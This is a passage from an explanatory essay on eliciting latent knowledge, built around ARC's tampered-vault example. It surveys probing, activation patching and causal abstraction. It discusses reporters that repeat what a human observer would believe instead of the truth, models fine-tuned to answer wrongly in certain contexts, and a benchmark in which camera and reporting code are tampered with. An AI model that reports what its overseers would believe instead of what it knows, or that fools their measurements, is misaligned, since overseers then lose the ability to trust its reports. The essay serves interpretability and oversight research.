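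They trained separate probes for the two labels on each *attention head* of Mistral-7B, a small language model. Attention heads are components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Probes on many heads could detect whether a statement was true. On most heads, probes for Noor's belief did no better than chance, but on a group of heads in the middle layers they were over 80% accurate. Some heads carried information about both, so one probe could sort the statements into all four combinations of true or false and believed or not believed.

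The model used this information poorly. When asked what a character believed, it was right in 95% of stories where the character saw the change, but only 33% of those where she didn't. Zhu and colleagues improved its answers by altering the activations of certain heads, which suggests that these traces play some role in its reasoning.

Later evidence on how stable the traces are is mixed. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), reports evidence that representations of belief become more reliable in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions. Representations of what is true are fairly stable, but representations of other people's beliefs shift with irrelevant changes in wording. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that attention heads in models that process images also distinguish what different observers know. This setting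 is closer to that of an owner watching a camera.

The most detailed account of how a model computes a belief comes from Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. In their stories, Bob fills one opaque container with a drink and then Carla fills another. The question might be what Carla believes her container holds. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the process appears to go as follows:

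1. The model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. At the word for each drink, it stores the drink's mark together with those of the character and the container.
3. When the question comes, it uses the marks for Carla and her container to look up the mark of the right drink.
4. It uses the drink's mark to look up the word itself, and answers with that.

If the story says that Bob can watch Carla, the model creates another mark that links them and uses it to add what Carla did to what Bob knows. Prakash and colleagues supported this account by copying activations between paired stories. In one pair, the answer was "coffee" for the first story and "tea" for the second. When they copied a mark that pointed to a position in the list of drinks from the second story into the first, the model answered "beer", the drink in that position in the first story.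 The copied activations therefore contained the drink's position in the list, but not yet the word itself.

The account counts against a permanent "Carla believes it is coffee" variable. The model stores the parts of a belief and combines them when a question requires it, so the predictor's variable for the owner's belief may not exist until something makes that belief relevant. The stories are also easier than the vault, because their characters' beliefs are either true or missing, never false. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism carries over to the stories Zhu and colleagues used, which do include false beliefs.

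Models can also confuse one person's knowledge with another's. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) tested models at successive stages of training on stories in which one character moves an object, sometimes without another's knowledge. The models generally learned to track the situation before they could account for characters' false beliefs. Even for the character who always knows where the object is, a 13-billion-parameter model's answers depended partly on what the other character knew.

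Correct answers about people's beliefs don't show that a network models their mental states. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) found that ordinary training on examples gave competitive results on tests of this ability, and argues that a model may pass them by exploiting patterns in the data, without reasoning about anyone's mental state. A capable predictor plausibly contains some information about human beliefs, but a researcher shouldn't assume that the network represents this information separately from the facts.

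### A probe is also a reporter

The researcher trains a probe on human labels to answer a question about the diamond from the predictor's activations. The probe is therefore a reporter, and it has the original problem. It may have found a variable for what the video shows or what the owner believes, and the researcher might label that variable "diamond".

Training one probe for the truth and another for the owner's belief doesn't help. The two sets of labels are identical on the 80 untampered episodes, so the same fitting procedure produces the same probe twice. Zhu and colleagues could separate the truth from Noor's belief only because the stories' writer knew about the almond milk. In the vault, nobody knows when undetectable tampering has occurred. True labels from staged thefts would only partly help, because a probe, like any other reporter, might learn to read what a more diligent observer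 would conclude.

In one way, the regress is less serious for a probe than for a large reporter. The probe is a weighted sum, which can't carry out human reasoning, so it can read the owner's belief only if the predictor has already computed it. Keeping the probe simple therefore rules out some human simulators. But every predictor of this kind has to compute the predicted video, and a simple probe could still read that. In the toy vault, the video and the owner's belief always agree, so this probe would give the same answers as one that reads the belief.

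### Adding a scale that the owner cannot see

A defender of structural resemblance would say that the researcher relies too much on labels, because the diamond variable's relations to many other variables should identify it even if every label is ambiguous. The toy vault had too few variables to test this idea well, so suppose the developers put a scale under the pedestal and train the predictor to forecast the scale's reading as well as the video. The scale reads "heavy" when the diamond is there and "light" when it isn't. The owner never sees the scale.

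The researcher can now compare each candidate variable with the forecast reading. The table counts the episodes in which the variable is on and the reading is heavy, or the variable is off and the reading is light:

| Candidate variable | Agreement in 80 untampered episodes | Agreement in 20 tampered episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond present | 80 | 20 |
| Video shows a diamond | 80 | 0 |
| Owner believes the diamond is present | 80 | 0 |
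| Camera tampered with | 30 | 0 |

The first variable stands out only in the tampered episodes. The researcher can find those without a human label, because they are the episodes in which the predictor forecasts a video with a diamond and a light reading.

The scale also removes the ambiguity between the diamond and the tampering. There are 24 ways to match four terms (diamond, tampering, video and scale) to four variables. Both the diamond and the tampering affect the video, but only the diamond affects the scale, so only one of the 24 assignments preserves all the dependences. Without the scale, two of the six possible assignments did. The owner's belief has a different place in the network, because it depends on the video and has no effect on the scale. The researcher has to change one variable and watch the others to confirm that these are dependences and not just correlations.

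The structural approach treats the scale's reading as one relation among several rather than as a label for whether the diamond is present. Suppose a thief leaves a replica that weighs the same as the diamond. A probe trained with the scale's readings as labels would report that the diamond is present. Under the structural approach, the researcher could also look for a variable that affects another forecast, such as the result of a later appraisal, in the way a real diamond would. If none of the predictor's forecasts depend on whether the diamond is real, training gives it no reason to track the difference, and there may be no latent knowledge to elicit.

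The harder case is the predictor's second set of variables, which represent the vault as the owner pictures it. If she doesn't know about the scale, her picture has no variable for its reading, so the dictionary that assigns every term to her picture fails. If she knows about the scale but can't see it, her picture includes the reading she would *expect*, and its structure matches the vault's again.

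In the tampered episodes, the owner expects a heavy reading because she thinks the diamond is there. But the predictor has to forecast the actual reading, which is light, so the researcher can trace the forecast back into the network and see which set of variables produces it. The relations inside each set don't distinguish the model of the world from the model of the human, so the researcher relies on a connection to something outside both, the actual reading, which the owner's mistake doesn't affect.

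This improves on labels, and it seems the best case for using structural resemblance in ELK. But thieves can interfere with scales as well as cameras, and the researcher still has to choose the variables and dependencies before looking for a match.

### When the predictor has different concepts

So far the predictor has had a variable for the diamond. Under ontology mismatch it may not. Christiano and colleagues describe three forms that this might take:

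- The predictor may work at a lower level than people do, in terms of atoms, for instance, where people think of solid objects and fluids. They find this a useful picture but don't consider it very likely.
- It may work at a higher level, for example by predicting long-term events from unfamiliar principles of sociology that never mention what any individual believes or wants.
- It may use concepts that are neither higher nor lower than ours and that people might not recognise as concepts at all. This "messy" kind worries them most.

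One hope is that people could still recognise the right translation if they found it. In a thought experiment, aliens who are simulating our universe give us the program and a way of turning its states into video. Discovering the program's rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years. But with the running program, we might work out within a few years which parts correspond to tables and people, and the correct answer might "click into place". If people could recognise the right translation, developers could perhaps turn that ability into a loss function for training a reporter.

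Christiano and colleagues are not satisfied with this hope because they want to describe how people would know a translation is correct. Structural resemblance offers a partial answer. A false translation may preserve a few relations by luck, but it is unlikely to preserve hundreds that the researcher chose beforehand. In the corridor, random links matched a five-place structure fairly often but rarely matched a ten-place structure.

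However, a researcher's sense that a translation fits is biased when the predictor also models people. The predictor's model of the owner's beliefs uses the owner's concepts, so it will fit them better than its unfamiliar model of the vault does. The translation that is easiest to recognise could therefore lead to a human simulator. Before trusting a good fit, the researcher should check that the variables she has found also produce correct forecasts where people are mistaken, as with the hidden scale.

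A translation may also be useful when the match is only partial. Suppose that the predictor has no variable for the diamond or the tampering. Instead it has V, for whether the video shows a diamond, and A, for whether the camera and the scale agree. This is enough to forecast both sensors in all 100 episodes:

| V | A | State of the vault |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | diamond present, no tampering |
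| off | on | diamond absent, no tampering |
| on | off | diamond absent, camera tampered with |

The researcher can work out whether the diamond is there by combining V and A, but more than one combination fits the data. "V and A are both on" gives the right answer in every episode, and so does "V and A have the same value". The formulas differ only when V and A are both off, which never happens in the data. In that case the video would show an empty pedestal and the scale would disagree by reading heavy, which favours the second formula.

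Some states have no translation. The predictor can't distinguish a diamond behind a camera that works normally from a diamond behind one that someone has tampered with, because both sensors read the same in either case. The researcher therefore can't create the setting of the two-part test in which the diamond is present and someone has tampered with the camera. She can still switch A from off to on and leave V alone. The diamond returns and the owner's conclusion stays the same, so a direct translator's answer should change and a human simulator's should not. But the tampering disappears at the same time, so she can't tell which change the reporter is responding to.

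Some researchers, including John Wentworth and David Lorell in their work on *natural latents*, are trying to find out when two models must share a concept. A simple version of the idea applies to the vault. Suppose a fact can be worked out from the video alone, and also from the scale alone. Suppose too that a model's variables account for everything the two sensors have in common, so that the video and the scale are independent once the values of those variables are fixed. Then the variables must determine the fact. If the fact could still vary with those values fixed, the video and the scale could sometimes imply different answers, which contradicts the first assumption.

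This guarantee would be useful because it holds however strange the model's variables are. It covers the diamond's presence in the untampered vault, but not once tampering is possible, because the video is no longer enough to tell whether the diamond is there. In 20 of the 70 episodes in which the video shows a diamond, there is none. To restore the guarantee, the developers would need at least two sensors that the thief has not tampered with and that each reveal whether the diamond is there.

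## Intervening to see which resemblance the reporter depends on

Sensors that the thief hasn't touched could help the researcher show that the predictor represents the diamond. She would still have to find out whether the reporter uses that representation. To do so, she can change one of the predictor's variables, leave the others alone and see whether the reporter's answer changes.

Williams proposes an experiment of this kind for language models. Many of these models have received only text, so critics doubt that their states represent anything else. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable, learns the statistical patterns in two castaways' messages and begins to reply in place of one of them. It might produce sensible replies about coconuts without being able to connect the word with a coconut. Williams thinks that, on a theory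 like Shea's, a text-only model could still represent the world, but only if it exploits a correspondence with the world as well as patterns in text.

He turns Shea's account of exploitation into two questions. *Causal sensitivity* is whether later processing depends on the relation among the model's internal states. *Success relevance* is whether the model does its tasks better when those states correspond more closely to the things in question. For example, distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. The frog's processing could be sensitive to the distances between those patterns, but their match with the asteroids would not help the frog catch flies.

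Success relevance depends on the task. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone noticed. A model that kept answering "Warsaw" would be wrong about the capital but right about what people are likely to write. Training on text alone rewards likely words. Williams argues that further training on human ratings can also reward truth, because the raters judge what the answers mean.

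Williams proposes an experiment in which a researcher adjusts the activations in one layer to match either the real facts or the patterns in text more closely, then compares the effects on the model's success. This requires cases where the facts and the patterns in text differ. Text might link Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, for example, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with Abuja. If the model relies on the real capitals, tightening the match with them should help more than tightening the match with text, and loosening the match with them should do more harm. Williams notes that this could be true even of a model that only predicts text. Such a model might work out the real capital first and then change its answer to imitate a badly informed writer.

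### From text to the owner's belief

In the vault case, the reporter may depend on a resemblance to the owner's beliefs instead of to the vault. A researcher studying capitals can look up where text and the world disagree. But the owner's beliefs differ from the vault only where she is mistaken, and when tampering is undetectable, nobody has the correct answers. The researcher therefore can't make the match with the vault closer in those episodes, or check the reporter's answers against the truth. Human ratings don't help either, since raters reward answers that match their own beliefs.

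Loosening the match is easier because she can do it on the 80 untampered episodes, where the labels are true and she doesn't have to choose between the truth and the labels as the standard of success. Suppose she reverses the variable for the diamond in 40 of them and leaves the predicted video unchanged. The direct translator is now right in only 40 episodes, while the human simulator is still right in all 80. If she reverses the video instead, the simulator is right in only 40 and the translator in all 80.

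However, the reporter that answers "present" if D or T holds would score the same as the translator. Tampering is off in all 80 episodes, so this reporter's answers follow D. To tell it apart from the translator, the researcher has to change T as well. She can also look at individual answers instead of counting successes, since the two-part test specifies which answers should change.

### Switching the variables in the toy vault

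The table shows how four reporters answer under four interventions. In the first two rows, the researcher changes D or T and lets the predictor recompute the video. In the last two, she overwrites the video and leaves D and T unchanged. The "both" reporter answers "present" only if the diamond is there and the owner would believe it is.

| Intervention | Direct translator | Human simulator | "D or T" reporter | "Both" reporter |
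|---|---|---|---|---|
| T is on; switch D from on to off | changes to absent | stays present | stays present | changes to absent |
| D is off; switch T from off to on | stays absent | changes to present | changes to present | stays absent |
| D and T are off; make the video show a diamond | stays absent | changes to present | stays absent | stays absent |
| D is on, T is off; make the video show an empty pedestal | stays present | changes to absent | stays present | changes to absent |

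Overwriting the video is the easiest of these interventions because the predictor outputs the video, so the researcher doesn't have to find a hidden variable. If the answer changes with the video, the reporter is not a direct translator. But if the answer stays the same, the reporter may still be the "D or T" reporter, which ignores the video and always tells the owner what she would have believed anyway. Overwriting the video cannot replace the first two interventions, but it is still worth doing because only the last row separates the direct translator from the "both" reporter.

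### Copying activations from one run to another

A real network has no labelled switch for D. Researchers often use *activation patching*, which replaces some of a network's activations with those from another run. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with a model that completes sentences about landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activations of one component.
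2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activations with the saved ones.
3. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

For the vault, the researcher could save the activations for D from an untampered episode with a diamond and copy them into a staged theft with a tampered camera. D and T would then both be on, a combination that the two-part test requires but that is missing from the data. An advantage of copying activations over inventing them is that the network has produced each copied value before, although it may not have produced them in this combination.

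A variable need not occupy a component of its own. Many researchers think that networks store features along *directions* in the space of activations, each of which is a weighted mixture of units. To patch a single direction **v** from run A into run B, the researcher computes

patched activation = act_B + (p_A − p_B) **v**,

where act_B is the original activation in run B, **v** has length 1, and p_A and p_B measure how far the two activations extend along **v**. Everything at right angles to **v** stays as it was in run B.

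Patching tests one variable at a time, while *causal abstraction* tests a whole account of how a network works. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes this framework as a common language for such research. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm and a map from the network's states to the algorithm's variables. The algorithm describes the network correctly if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. This is a structural correspondence in which causal dependence is the relation, so it is close to what an exploited correspondence requires. However, it does not establish what the variables stand for outside the network.

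Researchers usually measure the fit by *interchange intervention accuracy*, the percentage of patched runs in which the network gives the same output as the algorithm after the same change. The score depends heavily on which changes they try. Suppose a researcher's hypothesis is that a reporter copies D to the answer. She picks two episodes at random, copies D from the second into the first, lets the predictor recompute the video and checks whether the answer matches the second episode's D. On the 80 untampered episodes, a human simulator scores 100%, because the recomputed video matches D when the camera hasn't been tampered with. Over all 100 episodes it still scores 90%, because it fails only when the first episode has tampering (20 in 100) and the second has no diamond (50 in 100). If she repeats the untampered trials with the video held fixed, the simulator's score drops to 53%, while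 a real translator still scores 100%.

The researcher may also not know which direction to patch. *Distributed alignment search* uses gradient descent to learn a direction along which patching makes the network's behavior match the algorithm's. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom helped develop the method, discuss it in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They report that it showed a simple network carrying out an intuitive symbolic computation exactly, in variables spread over many neurons, so a search of individual neurons would have missed it.

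### Capitals and coordinates

Williams cites a study of how models recall capital cities as evidence of causal sensitivity. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) gave GPT2-Medium the capital of France as an example and asked for the capital of Poland. About two-thirds of the way through the network, the most likely next word was "Poland". One layer then added a vector to the activations, and the most likely word became "Warsaw".

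Merullo and colleagues copied this vector into runs on nonsense strings that don't suggest capitals, such as "table mug free China" repeated several times. "Beijing" rose to the top of the model's list of next words. Across all the countries and territories, the right capital rose from roughly 10th place to 3rd, and it reached first place in 21.3% of cases. The vector had no real effect in about 37% of cases, a failure rate that Williams also reports. For the capitals of US states, the failure rate was 20%. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model had only weak associations for countries that people seldom write about. The same method failed only 4% of the time when they used it to make the model capitalise a word.

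*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) gives examples of a similar effect in ordinary sentences. The model GPT-J continued a sentence about a visit to Mongolia by placing the traveller in Ulaanbaatar when a country-to-capital vector was added.

These interventions show that adding a fixed vector can change a country's name into the name of its capital. Williams speculates that the model computes the difference between its states for "France" and "Paris" and applies the same difference to "Poland". If so, the model's processing would be sensitive to a relation between its states, as a structural correspondence requires. But the experiment would give the same result whether the vector reflects which cities are capitals or which words people write together.

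In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) came closer to Williams's experiment by changing how well a model's states match the map. They used probes like those of Gurnee and Tegmark to read latitude and longitude from the activations of GPT-Neo, a small text predictor. They then pushed the activations for each city towards or away from the point where the probe would give the city's true coordinates, and asked the model to complete a sentence by naming the city's country.

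Pushing towards the true coordinates raised accuracy by only 0.0018, or about one extra correct answer in 550. Pushing away from them lowered it to almost zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already doing about as well as it could, so better coordinates barely helped. This is possible, but a large push can also disrupt a model's processing in general, making it get countries wrong whether or not it was using coordinates.

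Another of their experiments is better evidence because it tests a specific prediction. They trained a classifier to name a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer, then pushed the model's earlier activations for Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores rose for Argentina and Brazil and fell for Japan, China and South Korea. Random noise had no such effect on accuracy in this task. But the shift was too small to change the classifier's answer, so the model's state for Tokyo must contain other information about the country.

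Williams has two reservations. First, the models had learned only to predict text, so he thinks success should mean giving the more probable word, but Chen and colleagues scored answers against real geography. Second, they changed only the match with the map. To show that the model relies on the map, they would also have to change the match with patterns in text and compare the two effects. Similarly, an ELK researcher who changed only the diamond wouldn't learn how the reporter responds to the owner's belief.

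### Changing the board in Othello

In Othello, players take turns placing discs and flipping their opponent's, so the board position changes with every move. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) tests whether the Othello network uses the board position that a nonlinear probe can read from its activations. When the researchers altered the activations to correspond to a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to fit that board.

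The list of moves stays the same during this intervention, just as the video should stay the same when the vault researcher changes the diamond. The network's predictions follow its internal board even when the board no longer matches the moves. The first half of the two-part test is meant to detect this kind of dependence.

Linear probes, which use only a weighted sum, did poorly in that study. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) traced this to the concepts the researchers had looked for, which were black, white and empty squares. The network instead represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. A black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, so no single weighted sum gives its colour throughout the game. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" worked, and adding and subtracting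 vectors could then control the network's moves. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives an example in which pushing an empty square's representation along the "mine" direction makes the network treat the square as taken. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) uses the same concepts and makes the change at a single layer.

This is a mild case of ontology mismatch. The network's concepts differed from those of its first investigators, but a person could recognise them once someone suggested them, because "mine" and "yours" are ordinary ideas to anyone who plays the game. A predictor's concepts for a vault might be less familiar.

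Later work mostly agrees that the network models the board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes a world model as ideally a homomorphism, and takes training on Othello games as further evidence that language models can have one. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reads the original result as evidence that the network keeps track of the board and doesn't just exploit surface statistics. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) also treats the network as having learned a hidden model of the game. However, the 2023 study of linear representations found hints that the network may use several circuits to predict legal moves near the end of a game. Testing the board representation in the opening might therefore not show how the network makes later predictions.

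The Othello researchers could work out the true board from the moves. They used that board to train their probes and to check which moves were legal after each intervention. A vault researcher has no comparable way to establish whether undetectable tampering has occurred, so the regress about labels remains.

### A direction that seems to hold the variable

A patch can also succeed when the patched direction plays no part in the network's normal work. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny network that outputs whatever number *x* it receives. Its three hidden units take the values *x*, 0 and *x*, and its output is

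0 × (first unit) + 2 × (second unit) + 1 × (third unit).

Only the third unit normally carries *x* to the output. The first also carries *x* but is *disconnected*, meaning that the output doesn't depend on it. The second is *dormant*, meaning that it is always 0, although any other value would affect the output. Suppose a researcher patches from a run with *x* = 5 into a run with *x* = 1, along the direction that mixes the first two units equally. The hidden units change from 1, 0, 1 to 3, 2, 1, and the output becomes 5. The patch uses the difference in the first unit between the runs to change the second unit, which changes the output, while the third unit stays the same. The researcher might wrongly conclude that this direction stores *x*.

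The same arrangement could make a human simulator look like a direct translator. Let the first unit carry D, the second always be 0, and the third carry the owner's belief, with the same weights as before. The reporter answers "present" when the output is 1 and "absent" when it is 0, so in normal use it repeats the owner's belief. Suppose the diamond is present and the owner believes it is, so the units are 1, 0, 1. Patching the mixed direction from an episode without a diamond changes them to 0.5, −0.5, 1. The output falls to 0 and the reporter answers "absent", so the simulator passes the first half of the two-part test even though the unit for the owner's belief is still on.

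Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small, a language model. They gave it sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". The model relies partly on the order of the two names to predict this word. The researchers used distributed alignment search to look in two places for a direction that stores this order. One was a feedforward layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task. The other was the *residual stream*, the running total to which each layer adds its output. They also repeated each patch after removing the part of the direction that has no effect through the feedforward layer's output weights or, for the residual stream, through the corresponding later weights.

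| What they patched | Fall in the model's preference for the right name | Answers that switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feedforward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

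A fall of more than 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average. The direction in the feedforward layer looks suspicious because patching it had much more effect than patching the whole layer, and because removing the disconnected part eliminated most of that effect. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect.

Wu and colleagues object to calling such results illusions, which they regard as facts about how networks distribute information. They argue that the check for disconnected parts also rejects good directions. In the tiny network, the third unit clearly carries *x*. If a researcher removes the part of its direction that the output ignores and patches from 5 into 1 along what is left, the output is 1.8 rather than 5, so the patch loses 80% of its effect.

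The researcher gets that figure only if she leaves the shortened direction as it is. If she rescales it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 again. But the misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because the tiny network has only one output and so only one connected direction. The check therefore can't separate the good direction from the bad one in this example, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues say the distinction is artificial in the tiny network, since rotating the hidden layer makes the two directions swap roles. They think it is real in GPT-2, where a similar rotation would have to mix different components of the model.

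Wu and colleagues' criticism of the GPT-2 evidence seems stronger. In their view, a search found nothing if the resulting patch switches only 4.2% of answers, and their own searches often score far higher. They also distrust the measure of preference, because it would show a fall of about 50% if the probability of the right name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, even though the model's answer would stay the same. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure because several components often contribute to one answer, so three components that each had half the necessary effect would together reliably change the answer. In a separate experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues fitted a direction to a single pair of examples. Wu and colleagues reply that a direction should be fitted to many examples and tested on others.

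Neither side recommends trusting a direction just because patching it changes the output. For ELK, the risk is greatest if the researcher finds the "diamond" direction by searching for one that changes the reporter's answers, because that search favors the mixture of disconnected and dormant units. This is another reason to choose the variable from the predictor alone. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) takes a related precaution by dividing the activations into nearly independent parts without using the effect of patching to choose them. It patches these parts in the residual stream.

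### Maps that fit any network

Distributed alignment search normally considers only linear maps, which rotate the space of activations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any map is allowed, a researcher can map any network perfectly onto any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. These include that different inputs never produce the same activations and that a layer's activations can produce every possible output. Roughly, the activations then still contain the whole input, so the map itself can carry out the algorithm's computation. When the researcher changes one of the algorithm's variables, the map can convert the new value into whatever activations produce the required output.

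Sutter and colleagues confirmed this on untrained networks, where their nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the task with the two names. They also found good maps for small trained models that can't do the task. This is Newman's objection in a causal form, so intervening doesn't by itself remove the problem. With an unrestricted map, the researcher could fit the account "copy D to the answer" to a human simulator, provided its activations met the assumptions.

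Going back to linear maps blocks the proof, but a linear search would miss information that some networks store nonlinearly. For example, one predictor has no variable for the diamond, only one for the video and one for whether the camera and the scale agree. Two formulas fitted its data, "both are on" and "both have the same value". A weighted sum with a cut-off can express only the first, so the researcher would settle on that formula, which fails when the video shows an empty pedestal and the scale reads heavy.

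Sutter and colleagues say there is currently no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. But they also found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect score as training went on, which suggests a practical comparison. A researcher could fit maps of the same complexity to the trained network and to a copy with random weights, and count only the difference between the two scores as evidence. This would be like the shuffled-label control for a probe. It might show that the trained network had learned something relevant, but what it learned could still be the video.

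The Othello probes are a more hopeful precedent. The nonlinear probe for black and white computed part of the answer itself, because it had to combine whose turn it was with whether each disc belonged to the current player or the opponent. A simpler map worked once the researchers found the concepts the network used. So if only a complicated map fits, the researcher may have the wrong concepts, and has reason to look for others before accepting the map.

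### More than one explanation of the same network

Restricting the maps doesn't guarantee a single answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks on logical functions and tested every candidate explanation they could list. One function was XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute it in at least two ways: check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or check separately for "only the first" and "only the second" and combine the results.

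In a network with two hidden layers of three units each, Méloux and colleagues found many parts that could each compute XOR perfectly on their own. A single part often had several valid interpretations. They also tested two complete algorithms, and both achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy in more than one place in the network. Conflicting explanations of the network's intermediate computations therefore met the usual standards.

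XOR has only four possible inputs, so behaviour on this task rules out very few explanations. A predictor for a real vault would have many more variables, and each dependence among them would exclude some explanations. But a larger network also has many more places to look, so it's unclear which effect would be larger.

Méloux and colleagues question whether an explanation has to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network could accept several. If uniqueness matters, they suggest using stricter criteria or requiring an explanation to pass several kinds of test.

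An ELK researcher can accept some disagreement among the surviving explanations, such as whether the predictor works out the weight on the pedestal before or after the light in the room, provided they all agree on how the reporter's answer depends on the diamond and on the observations. She has a problem if the reporter copies D under one explanation and infers the owner's belief from the video under another. These explanations predict different answers when she changes D and keeps the video fixed, so they can both fit perfectly only if they identify different activations as D. More patches of the reporter won't show which activations are the right ones, so she has to go back to the predictor and its forecast of the hidden scale.

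## What experiments on trained reporters have found

The toy vault shows how an ideal reporter of each kind would respond to an intervention, but real reporters fit these kinds less neatly. Researchers usually study them by planting a fact or an error in a language model, training a reporter to read it out, and checking the result. The two-part test requires a reporter's answer to change with the truth when the human's conclusion is held fixed (the *truth condition*) and to stay the same when only her conclusion changes (the *belief condition*). None of the experiments below tested both conditions by intervening on the two variables, but several come close to testing one.

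### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

Mallen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to make systematic errors when it named Bob. They fitted linear probes to activations from Alice's questions and applied them to activations from Bob's. Probes on the middle layers usually gave the right answer even though the model's output was wrong.

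AUROC measures how well a probe separates true statements from false ones. It is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. If the gap ran from 0.5 to 0.9, the probe would score about 0.86. The method recovered 75% on questions harder than the ones used to fit the probe, which matters because developers will want answers to questions harder than any they can label.

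The knowledge behind these answers could sit in the network in three ways:

- The network represents the true answer whoever the prompt names, and turns it into Bob's answer at a late stage.
- It represents a single answer, the one that the named person would give.
- It represents Alice's answer and Bob's answer side by side, whoever the prompt names.

The probes' success with Bob is evidence against the model representing only a single answer. But because Alice is always right, the probes may be reading "what Alice would say" rather than "what is true". The labels would be the same in either case, just as labels from the untampered vault would be the same whether they tracked the diamond or the owner's belief that it is there.

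Replacing "Alice" with "Bob" changes whose answer the model gives but not which answer is true. The experiment therefore checks something like the belief condition, although it changes the prompt rather than an internal variable. Mallen and colleagues also changed activations along the directions their probes had found, but they did not intervene on the representation of Alice's answer, which is the true one. Doing so might have shown whether the network computes Bob's answer from the true one, in which case Bob's answer should change too, or stores the two separately, in which case it should stay the same.

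### Probes that need no labels

Those probes needed questions with true labels. Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed *contrast-consistent search*, which needs none. It fits a probe to pairs of opposite statements, such as "Are cats mammals?" followed by "Yes" and by "No". If p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the probe gives to the two statements, the method minimises this sum over all pairs:

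[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises probabilities near 0.5. The hope was that few features of a network besides its knowledge would have this structure.

In effect, this tests structural resemblance using a single relation, negation, and it leaves as much freedom as Newman would have predicted. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can get a perfect score. Let h be the feature's value, 1 or 0, and set p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h. The first term is then (h − h)² = 0, and the second is 0 because one of the probabilities is 0. In the toy vault, features for the diamond, the tampering, the video and the owner's belief would all score perfectly.

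The proof shows only that such probes exist, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to see which ones training would find. They gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and looked for a probe that separated positive reviews from negative ones. They then added the word "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt at random. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than chance. Two standard clustering methods now sorted the prompts by the added word, and so did contrast-consistent search in many of its 50 runs.

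In a more realistic version, the prompt said that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, with her opinion again chosen at random. The unsupervised methods predicted her opinion well but predicted the review's actual sentiment badly. In a third experiment, the prompt said that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but didn't give her opinion on the text in question. Almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search still gave her wrong answer for texts about companies. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values. The clustering methods mostly gave the right answer in this experiment. Probes fitted to true labels worked well throughout.

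Because Alice's stated opinion varied independently of the review, these experiments also test the belief condition from outside the network, and the unsupervised probes fail it. The experiments don't establish that a probe had found a variable for Alice's belief. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt. To find out, they would have had to change the suspected belief variable inside the network.

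They expected later unsupervised methods to have similar problems, because representing the beliefs of many groups and individuals helps a model predict internet text, and all of those beliefs have the same kind of consistency as knowledge. Most of the later reporters described here learn from labelled examples instead.

### A vault written in Python

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) turned ARC's vault into short Python programs. The vault is a list that starts with a Diamond object. A protector and a robber each carry out several actions, and three print statements then report the greatest shine of any item in the vault, the greatest hardness, and a description of the contents. In one program, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites the functions that report shine and contents. The robber then takes the diamond,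 but all three readings still look right.

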